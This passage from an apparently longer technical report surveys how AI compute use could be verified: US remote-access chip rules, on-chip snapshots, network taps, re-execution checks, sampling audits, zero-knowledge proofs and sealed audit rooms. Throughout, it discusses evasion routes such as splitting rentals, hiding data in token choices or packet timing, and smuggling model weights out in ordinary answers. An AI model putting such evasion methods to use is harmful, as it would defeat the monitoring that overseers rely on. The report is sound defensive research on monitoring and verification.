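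BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. An H100's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers it processes. That is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750.

The checks work roughly like this:

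1. The supplier asks the data centre how it vets its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls any of them, directly or indirectly.
2. If the computing for restricted companies will exceed the limit, the supplier applies for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.
3. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign. Holland & Knight explains that BIS will then presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use.
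4. If the supplier ships without a licence, it has to tell the recipient that serving restricted companies above the limit later on would need authorisation.
5. If the data centre does start serving them, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by avoiding the question.

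Most of what BIS calls an end-use control here depends on who the customer is. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the licence requirement "turns on the end customer". The clearest end-use test is the exception for systems that recommend products or content, such as those run by online shops and social media companies. The computing must be used only for that purpose, the system must not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Since the provider normally can't read the customer's code, it will mostly have to rely on the customer's assurances or on patterns in power use and network traffic to check the first two conditions.

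A limit on capacity avoids the problem of utilisation, because the provider only has to count the chips that restricted companies can access. This limit is also far stricter than the earlier example. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 16-bit operations. The limit therefore leaves a wide safety margin, but it also covers many customers who could never train such a model.

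Customers can still split their rentals across unconnected data centres. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one cluster over several buildings. But a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres appears to stay below the limit at each one, despite having 7,000 in total. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could still serve a finished model to users.

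### A rule that may lack a law

The Remote Access Security Act would give the government explicit power to control access to chips through the cloud. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had pressed Congress to pass the bill, apparently because the agency thought it needed that power. The bill had support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November. BIS issued the rule anyway, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports all of it. BIS argues in part that changing a chip's use from a permitted one to a prohibited one counts as a "transfer" of the chip, even if it stays in the same rack.

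BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already imposed part of the ban by requiring a licence when a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Those claims also give providers a reason to say as little as possible, because an honest answer about a long-standing Chinese customer could become evidence against the provider.

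### Who gets to read the customer list

Under the November rule, much of the information about customers goes first to the company that sells the chips or servers. The seller must keep records of the data centre's checks, which BIS can use to enforce the rule. BIS also receives some reports directly, including those on recommendation systems and monthly reports on certain shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries with a high risk of smuggling. American export law generally keeps licence applications from the public, but it doesn't hide a customer's plans from the American government.

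A cloud provider may not want its supplier to know who its customers are, particularly if the supplier also sells to the provider's competitors. Nvidia already receives data through Fleet Intelligence on how busy many foreign providers' machines are. If it also had the customers' names, it could work out which AI developers were expanding and where.

Many providers don't have the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that they may need to learn about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. WilmerHale considers the limit notably low, since the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance for small orders would have covered more than twice as much computing. The White House estimated that allowance at about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim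 Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

Raising the threshold would exempt more customers, but it would also make it easier to hide by splitting work among providers. Providers could also protect customers by reporting only totals, such as the number of chips each provider rents to all restricted companies combined. Totals reveal little about any one customer, but nobody can use them to find a customer that has split its work among four providers.

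An independent body could hold more detailed reports without learning customers' names. Each provider would combine a customer's company registration number with a secret key shared by all the providers, then send the body a hash of the result. A customer would have the same hash at every provider, so the body could add up that customer's computing use and ask for a name only if the total passed a threshold. The body couldn't identify customers by hashing known registration numbers, because it wouldn't have the key. But a customer using several shell companies would have a separate hash for each unless the providers first traced them to their owner, and one provider could expose every provider's customers by leaking the key.

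Foreign governments have to decide how far they will let an American agency set the terms for data centres on their territory. According to Morrison Foerster, American partners and allies were protesting against the Diffusion Rule when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The new rule also puts pressure on governments, because BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

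Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use to the government, its trade minister said in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare the imports with suppliers' sales records and check whether the power use matches the number of chips, without needing a customer list. They would still have to ask the providers who was renting the machines.

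## Recording what the computers did and checking samples

A cloud provider's bills show how many chips a customer rented, but not what the chips calculated. Several researchers want to fill this gap with records that a verifier can check by reading only a few parts. The owner of the computers keeps a full record of their work and gives the verifier only a commitment to each part, usually a hash. Later the verifier picks a few parts at random, and the owner has to reveal them. If the owner has changed a part since committing to it, it will no longer match its hash. The mailbox at enrichment plants also has operators submit their records before they know what inspectors will check.

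### Snapshots from inside the chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early version of this for the training of large models (Chinchilla is one of them). It has four steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware, which is the software built into a chip, pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip stores its hash.
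2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier receives hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the owner which training run each one came from.
4. The owner opens the matching transcript on computers that both sides trust. The verifier reruns a few short segments, starting from one saved copy of the weights and checking that the declared data leads to the next.

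The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. One chip usually holds only part of a large model, but even that part contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different training runs are very unlikely to produce the same ones by accident.

Inspectors don't need to see many chips. In one of Shavit's examples, a training run of about 10^25 operations occupies 314 Nvidia H100s for a year, and the owner has 100,000. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of having taken part. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it has saved at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The chance that an inspected chip holds incriminating evidence is therefore about 0.298%. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need to examine

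ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 chips a year.

Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to check 232,000 chips a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The transcript is the weak point, because an owner who has trained a forbidden model could try to construct a false one that leads to the same weights. The owner could claim that a snapshot shows only the random numbers with which training starts, or present one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. Shavit would address both by requiring the owner to generate all starting weights with a public method from a short declared number, so that the verifier can reproduce them. The owner could also commit to its training data before anyone knows what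 the snapshots will contain. But committing to the data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training.

Other researchers had already fooled an earlier method of checking transcripts, and Shavit left finding a secure method as an open problem. The firmware would also have to find the weights in the chip's memory and distinguish AI training from a climate simulation on the same kind of chip. Until somebody solves that, owners would have to exempt some chips.

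*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, still includes the idea of rerunning segments of training, and *OVIG* (2026) adapts it to companies that pay others to train models. The contractor commits to the whole course of the training, a committee reruns randomly chosen segments, and the customer pays only if every segment passes. However, the customer publishes the starting model and the data beforehand, so this version doesn't address how to verify training when they must stay secret.

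### A tap on the cable

Shavit's scheme needs chips with trustworthy firmware, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording at the cable instead of on the chip. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wants a system that rival states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on the market.

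The main instrument is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. It goes on the link between the outside world and a "pod" of perhaps a few hundred AI chips. Because the cables are optical fibres, the tap can be a splitter made of two fused strands of glass, which diverts some of the light. The splitter contains no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

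1. The contract enters the pod over the fibre, and the splitter sends a copy of the signal to the tap. The summary leaves by the same route, and the tap receives a copy of that too.
2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of data packets and hashes each group. It doesn't know where the bank's request begins or ends, or even that it is a request.
3. The hashes leave on another fibre, which a second splitter divides between the verifier and the owner. Both store them.
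4. The owner computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If the tap has sent anything else, the owner notices.
5. The owner keeps the plain traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
6. Some time later, the verifier names a random selection of hashes, which happens to include the bank's. The owner has to supply traffic that produces exactly those hashes, and it does so inside a closed computer system in its own building.
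7. That system runs the model again on the contract and compares the result with the recorded summary.

The owner fails the check if it can't produce matching traffic. If the traffic matches but the new summary differs, the owner may have declared the wrong model or settings, or something may have malfunctioned.

With the duplicate hashing in steps 3 and 4, the owner doesn't have to trust the verifier's tap. Cankaya would also build each tap from several simple devices from different suppliers, all computing the same hashes. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because a dishonest device could hide data in their last digits. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

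A dishonest operator could also hide data in the traffic, for example in the gaps between packets or in little-used header fields. Hashing wouldn't reveal this, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, add a gateway that erases such signals as the traffic passes. When the equipment needs random numbers, they use coin-flip protocols. Typically, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum becomes the result, so neither side can choose it alone. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

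Cankaya's target is for the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how much traffic the owner has to hash and store. If a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, and each request and its answer together contain about 24 kilobytes of text, the text comes to about 400 terabytes a day, or 2 gigabytes per GPU. Cankaya's estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times the customers' requests and answers. At that upper limit, keeping everything for 90 days would take 18 terabytes per GPU, which fits on one large hard disk. But nobody has published a full account of the traffic in and out of an AI data centre.

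Network taps are common. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic for legal audits. But there isn't yet a version that two hostile governments could accept, and Cankaya presents the design as a working draft for others to criticise.

Taps at the edge of a pod also suit inference better than training, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. To record training, the verifier would have to place the taps at the edge of the entire cluster, or tap the much faster internal network and sample its traffic.

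### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Step 7 depends on re-execution, which means running a recorded computation again to see whether it gives the declared result. Two runs of the same model often differ slightly even when the operator is honest, which complicates the comparison.

Chips round numbers after every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

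Servers usually answer several AI requests together in a batch. The batch size can affect how the chip splits long sums into pieces, which can slightly change the results. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports the size of this effect for the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent a text's meaning. On a GPU, changing the batch size altered individual values by up to about 10^−7 with 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−4 with 16-bit arithmetic. Repeating a run under identical conditions produced the same values.

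These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a language model's answer. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

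If a verifier accepts any small difference, a dishonest owner could use a version of the declared model that needs less compute, or hide a message in the choice between nearly tied tokens. Researchers have tried to prevent this by measuring how much runs vary when the owner is honest, or by recording enough about the original run to reproduce it exactly.

### Allowing for honest noise

Karvonen and colleagues take the statistical approach. The model's software normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a "seed". If the verifier has the same seed, it can work out which token an honest run should have picked. For each possible token it computes

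total = model's score + temperature × random number,

where the temperature is a setting that controls how much chance matters. The token with the highest total should win. The verifier doesn't have to write the answer token by token. It feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.41 for "car" and 12.40 for "vehicle", and the recorded answer has "vehicle". Rounding could plausibly explain a gap of 0.01, but a gap of 3 would be much harder to explain. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs on several kinds of equipment. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match.

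Karvonen and colleagues then altered the process in known ways. They measured detection with a score called AUC, calculated for false-alarm rates of up to 1%. A score of 1 means the method separates honest and altered runs perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. These are the approximate numbers of tokens the method needed to score close to 1 with two models of 8 billion weights each.

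| Alteration | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded from 16 bits to 4 | 300 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Model's working memory of the text rounded from 16 bits to 8 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most |

The method worked less well with a model of 30 billion weights when the verifier had to accept honest runs from two types of GPU. It still found the large alterations, but it could no longer reliably detect the change in temperature using its standard score. Detection was reliable again when the verifier used the same equipment as the provider. If a treaty let each country use its own chips, verifiers would therefore have to tolerate more noise, which could hide cheating.

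The provider can also record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Using this fingerprint, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. But a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the correct model afterwards and submit a perfect fingerprint. This weakness matters more to a rival government than to a paying customer. The token check is better at catching such text, because the text also has to agree with the random numbers.

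*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses token checks to limit how fast a thief can smuggle out a model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. With the 30-billion-weight model, the checks left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. A system that makes a million checks a day would raise fewer than 10,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

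### Reproducing every bit

Exact reproduction would remove most of this uncertainty. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested common inference software on Nvidia chips and found that repeated runs matched in every bit if five things stayed the same: the chip model, the weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Different chips of the same model gave identical results. Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, so the owner has to record one extra number per step.

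The main exception was software in which many parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in certain programs for models with heavily rounded weights. *Signed but Steerable* also reports that in one common piece of software that works with 8-bit integers, values changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. An owner using such software would have to record the whole batch, not just its size.

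The verifier doesn't need the same chips to check the result. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. For one of the main components of an AI model with 4 billion weights, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values that he compared. The owner could record a hash of one value from late in the calculation, and the verifier could check whether its own run produced the same hash.

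This lets rounding errors serve as evidence of undeclared work. If the owner claims to have processed eight requests at a time but secretly added a ninth, the ninth may change how the chip splits its sums, and then the hash will no longer match. But in Cankaya's tests, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave the same result, and with very long prompts the batch size often made no difference. Some developers now use software designed to give the same result for every batch size, which makes reruns easier but removes this clue. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on batch size.

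The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia hardware. Training adds calculations in which the order of the sums more often varies from run to run, although developers can keep the order constant by using slower or more carefully written software. One reader of Cankaya's system overview objected that keeping every program in a training system reproducible through every update would be a huge and permanent burden. Cankaya replied that leading developers already want reproducible training because it is more stable. Their interest is encouraging, but developers can tolerate an occasional unexplained difference more easily than inspectors verifying a treaty can.

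### A cheat who must not be caught

No sampling system can stop an owner who breaks the rules openly. Shavit and Cankaya both design for what the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell called a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it can still appear honest. As Cankaya summarises the idea, cheating doesn't pay when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If a government would lose five times as much by getting caught as it stands to gain by cheating, a detection rate just above 20% is enough to deter it. The risk of getting caught also grows with repeated attempts. If it is 5% on each attempt, the chance of being caught at least once in 45 attempts is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%.

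The assumption may fail when it matters most. A government that expected a decisive military advantage within months might not care whether inspectors caught it in a year. Cankaya acknowledges that penalties have to arrive in time. A government could also build a copy of the monitoring system and practise evading it in secret, so its real attempts might be much less likely to be caught than the designers had calculated.

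The formula for sampling cans of plutonium becomes simpler with this many records. If a fraction p of them is false and the verifier opens k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the number of records checked, k, has to be about 3/p, where p is the fraction of records with violations. It takes 299 checks if 1% of the records have violations, and 2,995 if 0.1% do. The total number of records hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

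A rule on AI, however, is more likely to concern the size of a violation than its share of a company's work. Suppose every H100 in a fleet runs for a year at 40% of its top speed, and each record covers the same amount of computing. The verifier would have to open the following numbers of records for a 95% chance of finding a hidden job.

| Size of hidden job | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
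| 10^26 operations | 37 | 377 |
| 10^25 operations | 377 | 3,780 |
| 10^24 operations | 3,780 | 37,800 |

If each record covers one chip for one hour, the smaller fleet produces 876 million records a year. Opening 377 of them means auditing about one in 2.3 million. The larger fleet needs ten times as many checks for the same job, because the job is a smaller share of its work.

Checking samples also requires only modest computing power. Cankaya considers an audit of 3,200 exchanges a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The audit would have a 96% chance of finding violations that affect 0.1% of exchanges. By his estimate, rerunning the 3,200 exchanges would take about three server processors working around the clock, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating a GPU's rounding.

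These figures assume that the forbidden work is somewhere in the records and that opening a false record always exposes it. If a check misses half of the false records, the verifier has to open twice as many records.

### Work that leaves no record

A tap at the edge of a pod doesn't capture what the chips inside send one another, so an owner could use some of them for an undeclared job that sampling the tapped traffic would never find. But the job is of little use unless its results leave the pod. If the verifier can reproduce everything that leaves through the cable, the owner can't hide the results in that traffic. The owner might instead try to carry out a disk, which guards can look for, or send a signal by radio or through the power supply.

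Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold such signals below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of plain text every second, which is enough to receive the answer to a short question.

The owner could use spare capacity to run a hidden job. One proposed remedy is a memory check, in which the verifier fills the pod's free memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. A server can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds even over a very fast network. If the replies are correct and quick enough, the random data is in that memory and a hidden model isn't. The owner would have to load the hidden model again afterwards, perhaps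 through the tapped cable.

Filling a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours, so the verifier couldn't do it often. Amodo, a British engineering company, has begun experimenting with wiping memory this way. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing alone.

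Resource accounting would compare the work an owner declares with the work its machines could have done. For example, a pod of 256 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could process about 512,000 tokens a second with a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If the owner declares 300,000, about 41% of the capacity is unexplained. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because chips generating answers often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The verifier would need to model the whole system accurately to know how much idle time is normal. Cankaya's draft mentions research on this but had no published results to cite.

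Electrical measurements could provide a separate check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether a GPU's supply current fits the work its owner has declared. The measurements come from an Nvidia H200 in an instrumented test system, where conditions are very different from those in a data centre whose owner is trying to disguise the pattern of current.

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of a permitted model for forbidden work. For example, an agreement might allow a model to be used to find security flaws in software but ban its use in attacks. Even if someone uses the model in an attack, the owner records the traffic correctly, the hashes match, and the rerun reproduces every token, because the declaration is true. Only the content of the request could reveal the violation, but a request to find a flaw may look the same whether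 it comes from the program's maker or an attacker.

Cankaya proposes that other AI models, which he calls inspector agents, read the opened records inside the closed system and report only a verdict. Unlike comparing hashes, this requires judgement, and the agents will sometimes be wrong. If real violations are rare, most of the alarms could be false, as with attempts to recognise training runs from power readings. Readers of the draft warned that a patient cheat could exploit this by letting its violations pass for false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya recognises that the two governments would need an agreed way to tell errors from cheating, but he doesn't propose one in the draft.

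## Opening secret evidence when neither side trusts the other's hardware

When a verifier selects a hash recorded by a network tap, the owner has to produce the traffic it was computed from, and a computer has to examine that traffic. The traffic may contain a customer's contract, part of a model's weights or an intelligence officer's question. If American inspectors examined Chinese records on an American computer, China would have to assume that the computer kept a copy, but if China ran the check on its own computer, the United States would have no reason to believe a report of no violations.

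Warhead inspectors have the same problem with information barriers, but an Apple IIe is powerful enough for their measurements. Rerunning a large language model takes processors with billions of transistors, and inspectors can't rule out tampering by taking such a chip apart. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya mentions a form of sabotage that changes only the trace chemicals that control how silicon conducts. The chip's layout stays the same, so the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust.

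The main alternatives are to rely on a chipmaker anyway, replace the shared computer with a mathematical proof, or have machines from both sides check each other in a sealed room.

### Relying on the chipmaker

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor designed to hide data even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so an operator who copies it gets only scrambled data. Attestation, the kind of signed check that Fleet Intelligence uses, lets an outsider confirm which program is running inside before sending the key that unlocks the data.

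Two organisations can use this technique to test a model while one keeps the model secret and the other keeps the questions secret. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support the technique, and Harack thinks AI companies and oversight bodies could use it at scale today. Anthropic describes similar tools for protecting its model weights from theft and showing that users' data stays private.

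Anyone who obtains the manufacturer's signing keys can forge a statement from a chip that doesn't exist. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the outsider also has to trust the vendor's firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing. A government could order a manufacturer on its territory to help exploit any of these weaknesses.

The operator also has the machine in its own building. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that extracted secrets from commercial trusted execution environments, and Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such attacks. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but in an inspection the guards work for the party under suspicion. Harack considers the technique probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets that a great power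 is determined to steal.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a shared computer. The owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, W. For a prompt x, a random seed r and a reply y, it then proves that

y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the model's calculation, written out exactly. Each government can check the proof at home on a computer it trusts, without ever receiving the weights.

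Much of a model's work consists of adding up long lists of products. A method called the sumcheck protocol can confirm such a total without repeating the addition. Suppose a calculation has only four products, which the prover has already committed to:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 1 | 2 | 7 |

The prover claims that they add up to 17.

1. The prover sends the formula 8 + x, which gives 8 as the total of row 0 and 9 as the total of row 1. The verifier checks that 8 + 9 = 17.
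2. The verifier picks a random row number, say 4. The table has no row 4, but the prover can continue each column in a straight line. Column 0 falls by 1 per row and reaches −1, while column 1 rises by 2 per row and reaches 13. These add up to 12, which matches the formula: 8 + 4 = 12.
3. The verifier picks a random column number, say 2. Continuing row 4 in a straight line gives −1 + 14 × 2 = 27. The verifier checks this one number against the commitment.

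A prover who claimed 18 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong total for a random row. The prover would then need a second false formula consistent with the first, and the last number would not match the commitment. Real systems choose from far more numbers than this example suggests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a set of about 2^124. Each round halves the table, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

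Some steps in a model, such as turning scores into probabilities, are not sums. For these, the prover uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that every input-output pair in the calculation appears in it. A zero-knowledge version also masks the numbers the verifier sees. Sable leaves out the masking, and Solberg estimates that reopening the same secret weights would reveal them after about 20,000 proofs.

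### From hours to seconds

Proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. AI chips are fast because they use small, approximate numbers, while a prover must use exact integers and account for every intermediate value. Solberg counts about 600 billion values that the prover must commit to for a single run of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights.

Proving time has fallen quickly. Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that took about 44 minutes per token with a model of 7 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. FlashProve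 takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens with this model. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The table adds two systems from a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

| System | Model | Work proved | Time on one GPU | Multiple of the plain computation |
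|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Not given |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 41–50 |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average, in batches | 72–94 |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion weights | One step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | 122–249 s | About 1,000 |

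The multiples aren't directly comparable. Solberg measured the plain computation with Sable's own software, while the FlashProve figure uses vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

Proving every answer would be too expensive at 70 times the normal cost, but auditors need proofs for only a sample. Cankaya calculated that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day at zkLLM's speed. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could prove about 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens a day, which would give nearly the same assurance. Many real requests are longer, and FlashProve can't handle those yet.

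Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a partial substitute, a proof that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. It can't show what data the developer used or how much computing the training took. The main proving work took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

### A true statement about a slightly different model

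FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer version of the model. The version that customers normally use does its arithmetic with rounded decimals, so its answers can differ. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer version's first choices, and none matched at every position. In Solberg's test, the two versions of a model agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A company that wanted to prove its answers exactly would therefore have to serve the integer version, which predicts text slightly less well.

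Song proposes leaving the normal service unchanged and proving randomly chosen pieces of its work, with an allowance for rounding. The default is 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. So many samples are needed because a dishonest company could prepare many false records in private and publish only one that passes. If half the work in a group is false, the chance that all 105 samples miss it is 1 in 2^105, so even 2^64 attempts are very unlikely to succeed.

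This setting can't reliably catch a company that falsifies just under half of the work. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the resources for the proof. Song designed the scheme to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model, but a government hiding one forbidden job could falsify well under a tenth of the work.

FlashProve also assumes that the person checking the proof has the question and the answer. Under a treaty both would be secret, so the proof would also have to show that they match the hashes from the tap. Solberg's measurements suggest that this would add little time. At about 2.8 microseconds for each 64-byte block, the main part of the hash proof for 24 kilobytes of text would take roughly a millisecond. But the tap would have to use the same hash function, and nobody has published a combined system.

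The verifier's secrets are harder to protect, because the owner has to run a test to prove how its model answered, and so learns the questions. Verifiers could use proofs to confirm which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as apparently tractable with current methods. But a confidential test of weapons knowledge would have to happen somewhere else.

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture (how its parts fit together), and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights. The checking software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team verified the protocol's mathematics with a program called Lean, but according to Help Net Security, this verification doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

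### Three machines in a sealed room

For these reasons Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as plan B. In plan A, at least three small computer clusters are in the owner's data centre, cut off from outside networks. The owner trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. They come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, so one flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

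1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to open through a data diode, a link that carries light in only one direction.
2. The owner supplies the records behind those hashes, and glass splitters deliver identical copies to every cluster.
3. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, reruns the model and tests the result against the agreed rules.
4. The clusters compare answers. If they differ, nothing leaves the room and both sides investigate.
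5. An agreed answer leaves through the owner's gateway, which converts the light to electricity and back again and changes its timing. This erases anything hidden in the signal. Another splitter sends a copy back to the verifier's cluster, which would notice if the gateway had altered the answer.

Unlike in the warhead case, neither side has to inspect the other's processors, because each relies on its own cluster. The diodes and splitters are simple enough for both sides to examine. A guilty owner could make its own cluster disagree with the others, but this would block the answer and trigger an investigation, and would never produce a false "pass".

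A computer simple enough for a government to trust completely would be too slow to rerun a large model. Cankaya therefore splits the job inside each cluster. A small trusted device sends the inputs to a fast, ordinary AI chip, then compares the chip's output with the recorded answer. Because the chip never receives that answer, a sabotaged chip can't fake a match without doing the calculation.

TrustGuard, a Princeton design, is a partial precedent. It uses a small checking device to recalculate an untrusted processor's arithmetic before any result leaves. Its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Nobody has built Cankaya's room, and the draft leaves open how to install the machines securely or even supply them with power.

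### Counting what can leak

The verifier's cluster has access to the owner's unencrypted secrets, so a dishonest verifier will look for ways to send them out. An answer with M possible values carries at most log₂ M bits.

| Answer to one audit | Possible forms | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A written report of 1,000 characters | 256^1,000 | 8,000 bits |
| The number of one suspicious record among 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
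| Pass, fail or no agreement | 3 | 1.6 bits |

Requiring all clusters to agree reduces the leak further. If the records are clean, the owner's cluster will answer "pass", and the verifier's cluster can't release a "fail" on its own. It can only agree or force a fault. That choice carries one bit per audit, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 audits, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys.

Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. If they allow at most three in 1,000 audits, the number of possible patterns is

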